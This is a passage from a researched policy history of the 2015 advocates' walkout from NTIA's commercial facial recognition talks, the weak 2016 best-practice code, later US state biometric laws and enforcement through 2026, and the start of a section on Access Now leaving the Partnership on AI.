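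In an email quoted in the New York Times' *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*, Szabo also said he thought the remaining participants could agree on transparency, notice, data security, and control over sharing facial data with anyone who would not otherwise have it. A year later, the final document covered those four subjects and not much else.

### Finishing without the advocates

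The next meeting took place on 28 July 2015. NTIA's *Agenda* (2015) shows two competing drafts, one from IBIA and one from NetChoice, and a plan to merge them into a single code. Szabo called the meeting "extremely productive" and said the process remained open to everyone.

In June, participants had expected to fix dates for meetings in July, September, October and November, but NTIA's record shows nothing between July 2015 and 29 March 2016. A smaller working group drafted the guidelines. Szabo, a member, explained the group's thinking in The Hill's *Business eyes facial recognition guidelines*. Companies should tell people when they use the technology, and a shop such as Macy's could not hide the notice "on the roof of the bathroom stall", though the guidelines were unlikely to dictate where it should go. People who disliked what they read could "vote with their feet" and shop elsewhere.

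Eggerton noted in *Facing Up to Face Recognition, Privacy* that no civil society groups came to the March meeting. Chester complained from outside the talks that lobbyists were drafting "purposefully vague proposals". On 15 June 2016, almost exactly a year after the walkout, Szabo and IBIA's Tovah LaDier presented the last draft, according to NTIA's *Agenda* (2016). The meeting ended the process, and NTIA recorded consensus among "a group of stakeholders", which did not include the civil society groups that had walked out.

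### What the final text asks of companies

The resulting three-page document is titled NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, though NTIA convened the drafters rather than writing the text itself. The "enforceable code of conduct" of 2013 had become "general guidelines", and companies could decide how to apply them.

Most clauses begin with the words "covered entities are encouraged to". A covered entity is any person or company that collects, stores or processes facial templates, except for government bodies. The drafters encourage companies to

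- publish their policies on collecting, storing and using templates, and update them after material changes;
- post a concise notice where they use facial recognition on premises they control;
- consider certain factors before deployment, among them whether enrolment is voluntary, what harm it may do, and whether the data could affect someone's access to a job, credit, housing or insurance;
- give people they identify the opportunity to control the sharing of their templates with an "unaffiliated third party that does not already have this information";
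- provide a way to contact the company.

Security gets firmer treatment. Companies "should" run a programme of reasonable safeguards suited to their size and to the sensitivity of the data.

The text contains no consent clause. A company can enrol people without telling them and still follow the recommendation on enrolment, as long as it considered beforehand that they would not know. The text also gives people no right to see, correct or delete their templates. If a company offers those options, its policy should describe them.

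The recommendations have broad exemptions for counting visitors, estimating their age and sex, and "security applications", which the drafters define to include detecting shoplifting and fraud. In December 2014, participants had been unable to agree on the anti-fraud exception. After the advocates left, the remaining participants resolved the disagreement by excluding the subject entirely.

The recommendations give people little protection on a public street. A company that identifies strangers by name as they pass a camera there does not control the street, so the recommendation on posting notices does not apply. It never has to ask permission. It can share the templates with its affiliates, and the drafters encourage it to offer people a choice only before it gives the templates to an unaffiliated party that does not already have them. Passers-by could read the company's policy only if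 they first learned which company it was. Szabo's advice to go somewhere else, which works for a Macy's shopper, does not help someone on the street.

The wording also affects enforcement, because the FTC would have to show that a company broke its promise. That would be hard to show when the promise was only to consider something, so a firm that adopted these recommendations would have taken on little legal risk outside the security clause.

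### Did the text get weaker after the walkout?

The walkout could not have weakened the text's consent protections, because the trade associations had never offered any. Other protections can be traced through the drafts, and the best starting point is IBIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Biometric Use* (2015). IBIA circulated it after the walkout and presented it at the July 2015 meeting, but its pages are dated August 2014. NTIA's compilation of November 2014 already attributes several of the document's clauses to IBIA, including those on encryption, retention periods and deletion, so at least those clauses date from when the advocates were still taking part.

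The middle column below comes from a version of the final document dated 24 March 2016, which NTIA published before that month's meeting.

| Subject | IBIA draft, dated 2014 and presented in 2015 | Draft of March 2016 | Final text, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before enrolment | None | None | None |
| Counting people, estimating age and sex | General notice recommended | Exempt | Exempt |
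| Use of the data | Only for stated purposes | Encouraged to state purposes | Policy should describe foreseeable purposes |
| Amount of data | Explain why it is relevant | Encouraged to keep only what is reasonably necessary | No recommendation |
| Seeing one's own data | A way to request it | Encouraged to provide a way | Describe the process, if there is one |
| Correction and deletion | A way to request them | Encouraged to provide correction, and removal if appropriate | Describe the process, if there is one |
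| Independent audit | Periodic | None | None |
| Security | Best practice, with encryption | Encouraged to take reasonable steps | Should run a programme of reasonable safeguards |

The IBIA draft was also voluntary, and the ACLU and Chester's group had been unhappy with IBIA's proposals since June 2014. But the draft included independent audits, limits on use and a way to have data removed, none of which are in the final text. The advocates' departure left industry with a weaker document than one an industry association had proposed.

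A few changes strengthened the code. Besides the firmer security clause, the final text added employment, credit and housing to the factors companies should consider, and it encouraged companies to update their policies after material changes. But the drafters replaced a recommendation to keep data accurate and complete with one to maintain its "integrity". A footnote defines integrity as assurance that the company creating the data "is trusted", which does not help someone the software has misidentified.

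The timing gives some reason to think the advocates' absence led to the removal of the recommendations on access, correction and data minimisation. These were still in the text on 24 March 2016 but were missing from the next draft NTIA published, on 1 May, which is almost word for word the final text. Civil society groups did not attend the only meeting held between those dates. Had the ACLU been there, somebody would have had to explain why the code should not encourage companies to correct a wrong template.

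Yet the ACLU would have had no veto if it had stayed, and Szabo's email of June 2015 suggests that NetChoice already had a narrow document in mind. The drafters also had to merge IBIA's text with NetChoice's, and two associations that each want their members' agreement can easily end up with only the terms that neither opposes. The code would probably have included some more secondary protections without the walkout, but it is very unlikely that it would have been any stronger on the issue that made the groups leave.

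### Who endorsed it, and whether CDT had gone back

NTIA's record lists statements on the final text from five trade associations: NetChoice, IBIA, the Consumer Technology Association, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the Software & Information Industry Association. All five welcomed the text. The record lists no statements from individual companies. *Statement of Carl Szabo* described the result as proof that "stakeholders from different worlds with diverse priorities" could work together, which is a stretch because every group listed is a trade association.

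NTIA thanked the participants for "the first ever nationwide guidance" on facial recognition. It also repeated that such processes are strongest when all interested parties take part, as Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* reported.

Six of the nine groups that had left signed a joint response, along with two that had not signed the 2015 statement, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and U.S. PIRG. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) says the text offered "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals". The groups complained that the drafters had not defined "control" over sharing and had given companies no help in weighing the factors they were supposed to consider. The "one good thing" they found was that the document helped make the case for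 legislation. California's Attorney General would later make the same argument from the failure of Do Not Track, but here it carried less weight because it came from the code's critics.

CDT is not among the signatories of the joint response, and NTIA lists a separate statement from it, but CDT had not rejoined the talks. Michelle De Mooy, CDT's deputy director for privacy, told Roberts (2016), in *Tech Industry’s Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups*, that the working group had never tried to bring the public interest groups back. She called the guidelines "vague" and "toothless" and disputed that they represented a consensus.

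Biometric Update's *NTIA finalizes commercial facial recognition code of conduct* quotes a passage from CDT's statement that is close to the 2015 position. De Mooy wrote that businesses should at a minimum notify people and seek permission, especially when tracking them in public or making decisions about jobs, health care, credit or housing. "The best practices don't even do that," she wrote. She was right about permission but slightly unfair about notice, which the best practices do encourage on a company's own premises. The ACLU and EFF are not on NTIA's list.

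### Mobile apps: privacy groups stay and the code goes unused

NTIA's first privacy talks, on mobile apps, ran from July 2012 to July 2013, according to the mobile apps page of NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. They dealt with a smaller question than the facial recognition talks did. NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (2013) covers brief notices that tell users what an app collects and shares. Hunton (2013) explained that a notice has to list categories of data such as location, contacts, biometrics and user files. The code did not require apps to ask users for permission.

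Privacy groups helped to write the NTIA's earlier short form notice code. World Privacy Forum's *WPF supports NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013) lists the ACLU and Consumer Action in the early drafting group. Consumer Action was represented by Michelle De Mooy, who later criticised the facial recognition text for CDT. The forum, also a member of the group, called the code an "incremental and positive step" and said its definitions were better than those in existing industry schemes. A trade body for app developers also listed CDT and EFF among the supporters, according to BNA's *NTIA Process Yields Privacy Code Seen As Unfinished Product*. So four of the nine organisations behind the 2015 walkout had accepted a compromise from the same agency two years earlier, which makes it hard to dismiss them as groups that would never have settled.

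Support for the code was limited. In the closing vote, two participants endorsed it in full, 20 supported it, 17 wanted further consideration and one objected, according to Benton's *Some privacy advocates question mobile apps agreement*. Supporters did not have to adopt the code. The advertising associations told BNA that the group had only frozen the text for testing.

The Consumer Federation of America refused to back the short form notice code. Its main complaint, in *CFA on the NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013), was that an app had to disclose sharing data with an outside advertising network but not with one in the same corporate group. Users would wrongly conclude that their data stayed with the app. Three years later, the drafters of the facial recognition text made the same exception by adding companies under common ownership to the list of recipients that do not count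 as third parties. The loophole got into both texts, although privacy groups had stayed in the first talks and left the second.

Keeping civil society groups in the talks did not lead to wide adoption either. *Is "Compromise" a Dirty Word?* (2013), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that had supported the code, reported that companies were deploying and testing the notices. Three years later, Inside Privacy wrote that few members of the group had agreed to adopt the code. The Insights Association (2016), which represents market researchers, wrote that "hardly anyone" had. Its account deserves more weight than the early optimism because it took part in the talks and mostly approved of NTIA's approach.

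### Drones: stronger words, uncertain uptake

The talks on drones took place while the facial recognition text was being finished, which makes them a closer comparison. President Obama ordered them in February 2015, and participants reached consensus on 18 May 2016. Future of Privacy Forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Group Finalizes Agreement on Best Practices for Drone Use* (2016) described agreement among a wide range of privacy groups and industry participants, although some participants declined to support the text.

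The law firm Wiley summarised the drone code in *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process; Releases Consensus Document on Voluntary Best Practices* (2016). Drone operators should give notice, minimise the collection and storage of data that identifies particular people, limit how they use and share it, secure it, and follow the law as it changes. Some of the language is weak, such as notice "where practical", a phrase that Mondaq (2016) picked out. But the code does recommend minimising data, which the drafters of the facial recognition text dropped from their recommendations that same spring. The obvious difference between the two groups is that the drone group still included privacy advocates.

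This is only suggestive. A drone operator filming a field can easily avoid identifying people, but a facial recognition company's business is identifying people, so the same restraint would limit it far more.

Exemptions were the one thing participants reliably won by staying in the talks. News Media Alliance's *NTIA "Best Practices" on UAS Privacy* recounts that news organisations took part in the drone talks to protect their right to report and photograph. The final code does not restrict newsgathering. The market researchers brought a white paper to the first facial recognition meeting, and the recommendations do not cover most of their work. An exemption is easy to grant because the other participants give up nothing. Consumer groups want obligations, which are harder to win because the companies that would bear them are also negotiating the code.

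Inside Privacy wrote in June 2016 that it was not yet clear whether industry would follow either the drone or the facial recognition text. The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, did republish and promote the drone code. It also argued that voluntary self-governance can be more "practical and effective" than slow legislation, so a code that privacy groups had helped to write was used to argue against a law. Wiley thought the best practices might instead form the basis for later federal, state or local rules. The advocates who stayed had influence over a text that could affect later policy, which the nine who left the facial recognition group had given up.

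### Kaminski's argument and the three codes

The three codes allow a test of Kaminski's argument that NTIA's talks struggled because they lacked a penalty default, an unwelcome rule that companies would bargain to avoid. She thought the problem was worst with new technologies, which NTIA had chosen to work on. She also thought companies might not participate meaningfully or adopt the resulting code.

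The facial recognition talks fit this diagnosis well. Trade associations took part for over two years and conceded almost nothing that would change a product. Grant and Simpson gave the same diagnosis when they walked out, though they were explaining their own decision and had a motive to blame the structure of the talks.

The comparison between mobile apps and Do Not Track counts against a simple version of the theory, in which a threat produces a deal and its absence prevents one. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the mobile app participants had reached agreement without "any immediate legislative or technical threat", while the Do Not Track group had faced both kinds and agreed on nothing. But Kaminski's argument also concerns adoption, and there the mobile code failed as she would expect. Companies risked nothing by supporting the text in a meeting, but few put the notices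 into their apps, which would have exposed them to FTC action if the notices were wrong.

The drone code is the hardest of the three for her theory to explain, because participants agreed on somewhat firmer terms even though they faced no federal drone privacy law. AUVSI preferred self-governance to legislation, which hints that the industry thought a law was possible and wanted to act first. If so, the case would fit her theory. But it can't settle the matter without evidence on how many operators followed the code.

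The three cases suggest that people can agree on a text even when they face no unwelcome outcome if talks fail, but that the lack of one limits what they will put in the text and how many will use it. Participants repeatedly agreed on notice, which is easy for companies to give, but never on opt-in consent for facial recognition, which could have removed most people from a company's database.

The companies already faced an unwelcome rule in Illinois and Texas, which required consent, but those laws produced no visible concession in the talks. The likely reason is that a voluntary code could not exempt anyone from them. A company doing business in Illinois had to comply with the state's law whether the talks succeeded or failed, so agreeing to consent in Washington would have gained it nothing there and added a new restriction elsewhere. A penalty default pushes companies towards a deal only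 if the deal lets them avoid the penalty. NTIA had no power to offer that, which gave advocates who wanted opt-in consent a good reason to follow Bedoya's advice and take the question to the states.

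## Facial recognition law after the walkout, 2015 to 2026

US law on commercial facial recognition is much stricter in 2026 than it was when nine advocates walked out of the NTIA talks in June 2015, although Congress has done almost nothing to bring this about. Companies have paid billions of dollars under state laws on biometric data (body measurements that can identify a person, such as fingerprints and faceprints). Very little of this change resulted from the walkout. The laws that led to the biggest payments were already in force, and the best argument that the walkout had any influence relies on a two-day fight in Illinois in May 2016.

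### The laws that came first

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, more than five years before the NTIA talks began. The ACLU of Illinois had pushed for it after a company sold its database of customers' biometric information during bankruptcy, according to EFF's *The Illinois Biometric Privacy Statute Survived a Recent Attack*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and any "scan of hand or face geometry". Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must destroy the data once the purpose is met or three years after the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data, even with permission.

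People can sue companies that violate their rights under the act for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. Private lawyers could therefore enforce the act without waiting for state officials. Facebook already faced two such lawsuits by the time of the walkout.

An earlier version of the Illinois bill listed facial recognition by name. The final act omits that phrase and excludes photographs, so a company that makes faceprints from uploaded photos could later argue that the act did not apply to it.

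Texas had a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. The law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a record of their face for a commercial purpose. It took effect in April 2009, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 503.001*. More than a decade passed before Texas sued Facebook under the law, and the law firm ZwillGen says the state had rarely if ever used it before then.

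Bedoya argued for building on these laws in Slate's *Facial Recognition Privacy Talks* (2015), published shortly after the walkout. He reported that representatives of Facebook and Microsoft had joined the trade groups in rejecting a general opt-in rule, and that Microsoft said afterwards it would support one if that were the consensus. Almost all the big consumer technology companies already practised opt-in, but he argued that trade associations refused it because they have to suit their least protective members and have no customers of their own to lose. He again recommended turning from Washington to the states, noting that California alone had passed more than two dozen privacy laws since 2009.

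In June 2015, the law firm Mintz predicted in *Recognizable Faces Disappear from Facial Recognition Meetings* that more states would pass laws like those in Illinois and Texas, and that the advocates would ask Congress for a federal law.

### Two days in Illinois

By spring 2016, the Illinois act was becoming expensive for companies. Shutterfly, a photo-printing company, settled a lawsuit under it in April. Google was facing another, and in May a federal judge refused to dismiss the class action over Facebook's "tag suggestions", which used facial recognition to name people in uploaded photos.

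On 26 May, just before a holiday weekend and the end of the legislative session, State Senator Terry Link filed an amendment to a bill on unclaimed property. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 6074* (2016) would have replaced the whole bill with new definitions for the biometric act. The new definitions excluded digital as well as physical photographs, and any information derived from them. They also redefined a "scan" as data from an in-person process in which a detector or "electronic beam" passes over part of the body.

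The amendment would have kept the consent rule and the right to sue but removed most of what they applied to. EFF's *House Bill 6074 Senate Amendment 1 (biometric privacy)* (2016) pointed out that nearly all face and iris systems start from a digital photograph. Only fingerprints and voiceprints would therefore still have had effective protection. EFF added that it knew of no biometric scanner that used electron beams.

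Link's text also described the changes as "declarative of existing law". By passing it, the legislature would have declared that the act had never covered photographs, which would have helped companies already in court. Illinois PIRG (2016), a consumer group, objected that the amendment took away people's protections retroactively.

Chris Dore, the lawyer leading the class action against Facebook, blamed Facebook and Google for the amendment. He admitted to Roberts (2016), in *Tech Giants Allegedly Behind 11th Hour Push to Gut Face Recognition Law*, that his evidence was circumstantial, such as Facebook's hiring of a Chicago law firm known for lobbying. Facebook would neither confirm nor deny helping to draft the amendment, but said it appreciated Link's effort to clarify the law.

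The privacy groups responded within a day. EFF's letter of 27 May had eleven signatories. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum sent another to Senator Daniel Biss, co-signed by six groups or individuals. Five signatories of the 2015 walkout statement signed at least one of these letters: Bedoya, Jeff Chester, Susan Grant, John Simpson and Linda Sherry of Consumer Action. EFF and the ACLU had also joined the walkout, and the ACLU took part in the response through its Illinois branch. The Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the bill separately. Common Sense Media is the only one of the nine walkout groups with no recorded role.

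Link put the amendment on hold that same day. EFF wrote its letter after that decision. In it, EFF first thanks Link for having decided "earlier today" not to move the amendment, then states its objections for the record. EFF's account the following month, however, describes the withdrawal as coming "amid this chorus of dissent", which suggests that the letters contributed to it.

Other pressure may have reached Link first. The National Law Review reported heavy lobbying by opponents before the hold, and the Illinois Attorney General also opposed the bill. Link gave no reasons, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Proposed Amendment to Illinois Biometrics Privacy Law Introduced Then Stalled* (2016). The hold may not have been final. Dore told Roberts (2016), in *Push to Weaken Face Recognition Law Falls Short, For Now*, that the amendment had faltered at a committee hearing on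 the Sunday. If so, the letters may have helped keep it from coming back over the weekend, when Dixon (2016) and her co-signers were still asking Biss to oppose it.

Further attempts to amend the Illinois law followed. EFF (2018) opposed a bill that would have exempted face recognition, and Consumer Federation of America's *Public Interest Groups Oppose Amendment Undermining Illinois’ Biometric Information Privacy Act* warned that it would strip residents of rights they had held for a decade. "It's hard to get consensus on it," Link told the Daily Herald about changing the law. The act still covers scans of face geometry.

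### Washington State leaves out faces

The privacy groups had less success in Washington State, where they needed legislators to pass a bill. In January 2015, five months before the walkout, Representative Jeff Morris introduced one that would have required companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. The bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1094* (2015), expressly covered "facial imaging" used for identification. The state House passed a version by 91 votes to 6, but it stalled in the Senate.

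Morris tried again in 2016 with new definitions. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1094* (2015) protected biometric data only when a company used it to confirm the identity of someone accessing "a system or account". EFF's lawyer Tien (2016) pointed out in *Opposition to HB 1094* that this would let a shopping mall scan its visitors' faces for marketing, because people walking through a mall are not logging in to anything. Tien also worried that others would conclude from the bill that legislators were comfortable with every kind of collection it left out. Business groups also opposed the bill, for different reasons, and the Senate again let it lapse after the House had passed it by 87 to 10, according to GeekWire.

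Morris's third attempt passed the House by 81 to 17 and the Senate by 37 to 12 in April 2017, making Washington the third state with a biometric privacy law. The law dropped the restriction to systems and accounts and instead excludes any "physical or digital photograph, video or audio recording or data generated therefrom". In *Washington Becomes the Third State with a Biometric Law* (2017), Covington interpreted this exclusion as leaving the law little application to facial recognition. News readers could easily have missed this because GeekWire listed facial recognition among the identifiers the bill dealt with.

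The consent rule had also become weaker. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1493* (2017), a company can give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later use. The rule applies mainly to companies that pass on biometric data for unrelated marketing and does not apply to security purposes.

| | Illinois (2008) | Texas (in force 2009) | Washington (2017) |
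|---|---|---|---|
| Faceprints made from photos or video | Covered, according to the judges in the early cases | Covered as a "record of face geometry" | Excluded |
| What a company must do first | Give written notice and obtain a written release | Inform the person and obtain consent | Give notice, obtain consent or offer a way to prevent later use |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone whose rights a company has violated | Attorney general | Attorney general |

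Washington's exclusion closely resembles the one Link had proposed in Illinois a year earlier, and both use the phrase "physical or digital". The industry witnesses in Washington also wanted the law limited to identifiers that companies collect from people in person, which matches Link's definition of a scan. Judging by the wording, industry lawyers may have been offering the same language in both states, but nobody has documented who drafted it.

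At the House hearing in January 2017, only Morris and a co-sponsor spoke for the bill. At the Senate hearing in March, Morris alone spoke for it, and he faced two technology trade groups and the state business association. No privacy group testified at either hearing, less than two years after Bedoya had urged advocates to go to the states. Privacy groups may have written letters or talked to legislators privately, as EFF had in 2016. Still, the Washington hearings suggest that advocates who leave one forum may not have the staff to take part in the next.

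Washington legislators came close to a stronger rule in February 2020, when they rejected an attempt to remove commercial facial recognition from a wider privacy bill (Global Data Review, *Washington Privacy Act’s facial recognition rules draw criticism*, 2020). A month later they failed to agree on the bill itself (Pozza and Garriott, *Recapping Washington State’s Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills*, 2020). A later Washington law on health data defines biometric data more broadly than the 2017 act (Quarles, *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act*).

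### What the lawsuits cost

Facebook paid $650 million to end the Illinois class action that Link's amendment would have undercut, and in 2021 it shut down its face-recognition system. By 2025 Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had each paid Texas $1.4 billion over allegations that they had used people's facial data without permission, according to WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of face images from the internet to build a search engine popular with police, settled a case for $51 million in March 2025. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay $9 million in Illinois over a school product that recorded pupils' voices and faces.

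Companies paid under the Texas statute only once an attorney general was willing to sue, which shows how little a statute can do when nobody enforces it. In Illinois, by contrast, class-action lawyers had been bringing cases since at least 2015, which is probably why Link's amendment dealt with the definitions those cases depended on.

Even the Illinois act cannot be enforced against every company. PimEyes, a face search engine that anyone can use to look up a stranger, withdrew from Illinois because of the law, but a lawyer found that residents' faces were still in its database and sued. The lawyer, who told WBHM "it felt like we were suing a ghost," spent nearly two years trying to serve papers on the company, including at addresses in Dubai and Belize, and then gave up.

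Illinois has since cut what a company can owe. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company commits a new violation each time it scans someone. A worker who clocks in and out with a fingerprint on 250 days a year is scanned 500 times, so at $1,000 per negligent violation, the employer could have owed $500,000 a year for that worker. The court acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" and left the problem to the legislature.

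In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind, which reduces the worker's maximum in the example to $1,000. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court applied the limit to lawsuits already pending when it became law, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026. The judges reasoned that the amendment changed the remedies but not what companies may do.

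The 2024 change did weaken the act, since fear of enormous damages had given companies a strong reason to settle. But companies still need a written release, and a class of a million people can still seek a billion dollars. The change was milder than what Link proposed in 2016.

### Police bans, federal bills and the FTC

Cities began banning facial recognition in 2019, with San Francisco and Oakland among the first. By June 2021 campaigners had won bans in 20 cities and counties, according to the ACLU of Northern California (2021). These bans mostly restrict governments, whereas NTIA had limited its talks to commercial use, so they are hard to attribute to the walkout, even though several of the groups that left the talks also campaign against police surveillance.

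The campaigns had causes other than the walkout. In September 2019, Fight for the Future's *30+ organizations plan grassroots push* (2019) announced a campaign by more than 30 organisations against law enforcement's use of facial recognition, citing racial bias and state control. State laws also focused on law enforcement. California barred police from using facial recognition in body cameras in 2019, and Maine restricted its use by law enforcement in 2021 (S&P Global, 2021). Some campaigners also turned to companies. In April 2021 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, argued in a statement that corporations should stop using the technology altogether (Common Dreams, 2021). This went well beyond the opt-in rule the nine advocates had asked for in 2015.

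Congress passed no general rule for companies. When the NTIA text came out in June 2016, Michelle De Mooy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Roberts she hoped the failure to include public interest groups would lead Congress to take an interest. Senators introduced the Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019, which would have required consent, and the National Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2020, which would have copied much of the Illinois act, including the right to sue. Neither reached a vote. EFF's Adam Schwartz, who has lobbied for a federal version of the Illinois act, blames industry lobbying for the lack of progress.

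The FTC went further than Congress, using a law that long predates facial recognition. In May 2023 it adopted a policy statement on how Section 5, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, applies to biometric technology. That December it settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The software falsely flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, and Rite Aid agreed not to use such surveillance for five years, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) adds that the company ran the systems from 2012 to 2020 without checking them for accuracy or bias.

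Rite Aid's conduct spanned the entire NTIA process, but the 2016 best practices would not have covered it because they exempt systems for detecting shoplifting. The FTC charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) explains, and with violating an earlier settlement. An unfairness charge does not require a broken promise, so the agency can act against a company that never signed a code if it can show serious harm to customers. Its case is harder when the software makes no errors and the only complaint is that nobody asked permission.

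### Bedoya at the FTC

Bedoya became an FTC commissioner in May 2022 and voted on biometric policy as an official of the government that had convened the failed talks. He is the most obvious personal link between the walkout and later regulation.

Bedoya did not draw that link or mention the NTIA talks in *Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023), which he gave when the FTC adopted its policy statement. He dated his interest in the subject to a July 2012 congressional hearing on face recognition that he had helped organise as a Senate aide. He opened with a Detroit teenager whom a skating rink had turned away after its software mistook her for someone else. He also cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose 2018 study found that commercial gender classification systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

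One passage is close to the 2015 example of the stranger on a public street. In it, Bedoya urged companies that track sensitive information in secret, so that people cannot avoid it, to consider whether they should use the technology at all. But he held this concern before he joined the talks, and would have brought it to the FTC even if he had not walked out.

His career better explains his influence. After the walkout, he co-wrote a 2016 report on police use of facial recognition, according to IAPP's *Alvaro Bedoya*. When the White House nominated him to the FTC, it credited his research with preparing the way for a 2018 federal law on bias testing in airport systems, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Biden Nominates Alvaro Bedoya to Serve as an FTC Commissioner*. Leaving the talks may have given him more time for that work, though he has not said so.

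### State law in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded laws restricting the mass collection of biometric data, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that WBHM cited. Oregon approved an opt-in rule for face, eye and voice data in 2024. Colorado's 2025 rules require consent for facial and voice recognition and ban selling the data.

Texas also updated its law in 2025 as part of an act on artificial intelligence. The state's *Business and Commerce Code* now specifies that a picture of someone on the internet does not in itself count as consent to capture their biometric data, unless that person made it public. The clause directly addresses what Clearview had done.

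On paper, several states now require what the trade associations refused to accept in 2015, but most of these laws differ from the Illinois act in two important ways. A company can usually get consent through a tick-box in its terms and conditions, a method the legal scholar Michael Karanicolas called "clearly ineffective" because nobody reads the terms. Most states also leave enforcement to an attorney general, as Texas did during the years when it hardly used its law.

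A strict consent rule would in practice forbid companies from identifying people on a public street, because passers-by have no terms and conditions to accept. Whether the rule actually stops companies depends on someone finding out and bringing a case.

### Testing the link to June 2015

The move from the NTIA talks to state legislation is well documented. Bedoya called for it in print, and five signatories of the walkout statement signed letters in Illinois eleven months later. In a June 2016 article, EFF presented the NTIA talks, the Washington bill and the Illinois amendment as parts of one struggle. Roberts wrote in his reporting that the collapse of the talks had left the Illinois act as the only real restriction on companies.

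Evidence that the walkout changed anyone's vote is much harder to find. Link did not cite the walkout when he shelved his amendment, and neither of the letters of 27 May mentions it. In Washington State, Morris argued that personal data was being collected in secret and that people cannot replace their bodies as they can a password. When the legislature's staff summarised the background for senators in 2017, they cited the FTC's 2012 recommendations but did not mention the talks that had collapsed since.

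The same documents count against the fear that industry would use the weak 2016 best practices to block stronger law. Opponents of the Washington bill argued that existing laws already protected people, that the definitions were unclear and that regulation should not get ahead of the technology. The official summary records no one citing the best practices. Washington's exemption for security purposes was not borrowed from the final NTIA text, because it was already in Morris's bill months earlier, in early 2016. The Illinois fight was also over before that text existed. Lobbyists may have used the text in private, but if it was persuasive, they had good reason to cite it in public too.

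Most of what happened had other causes and could have happened even if the nine advocates had stayed in the talks. The lawsuits were brought under the 2008 act, and the Texas payments came from a law of similar age. Concern about police drove the city bans, while false matches and bias were central to the Rite Aid case. Clearview also prompted a wave of activity. In January 2020 more than 40 groups, including EFF and two others that had left the NTIA talks, asked a federal oversight board to recommend suspending government use, citing the New York Times' reporting on the company, according to Biometric Update's *Groups call for suspension of U.S. federal facial recognition*.

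Groups that had not signed the walkout statement offer a rough comparison for the defence of the Illinois act. The World Privacy Forum, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the PIRG groups opposed Link's amendment just as quickly as the groups that had signed. EFF and the ACLU of Illinois had contributed to the act before it passed, according to the Daily Herald, so they were unlikely to ignore an attempt to dismantle it. Leaving the talks had also freed little of anyone's time, since NTIA recorded no meetings between July 2015 and late March 2016.

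If EFF and the ACLU had stayed and endorsed a national code without a consent rule, Link could have presented his amendment as bringing Illinois into line with what privacy advocates accepted elsewhere. They did not need to leave to prevent this, because they could have stayed and refused to endorse the text. Leaving did make their position clearer to the press, and perhaps to a few legislators.

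On this evidence, the walkout probably strengthened facial recognition law slightly, if it had any effect, and there is no good sign that it weakened the law. The advocates lost some influence over a document that no company is on record as adopting. Their one clear victory came in a state that already had a strong law, where they only had to stop a bill at the end of a session. Passing a new law requires majorities in two chambers, usually against organised business opposition, and the act that Washington State passed does not cover most facial recognition.

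## The Partnership on AI and Access Now's resignation

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation through which technology companies, universities and civil society groups develop guidance on artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set it up in September 2016. Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined in May 2019 and resigned in October 2020, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking. It appears to be the only civil society group that has left in public protest, so the case mostly shows what one group can achieve by leaving while others stay.

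The founders wanted the partnership to carry out research and recommend best practices. The announcement said it did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Associations Now (2017) reported that 22 organisations had signed up in May 2017, 14 of them non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). The ACLU had joined earlier that year. EFF, CDT and the ACLU had all walked out of the facial recognition talks in 2015, but they were evidently still willing to work with companies.

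### Who pays and who decides

Partnership on AI reported that 53% of its revenue in 2025 came from companies and the other 47% from philanthropy. Each corporate member contributes annually and cannot reserve the money for a particular project, according to the partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The board approves strategy and new members but does not decide what individual projects recommend.

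These rules make it hard for any one company to dictate a result. But the partnership depends on companies as a group, because they provide about half its income and would have to carry out most of its recommendations.

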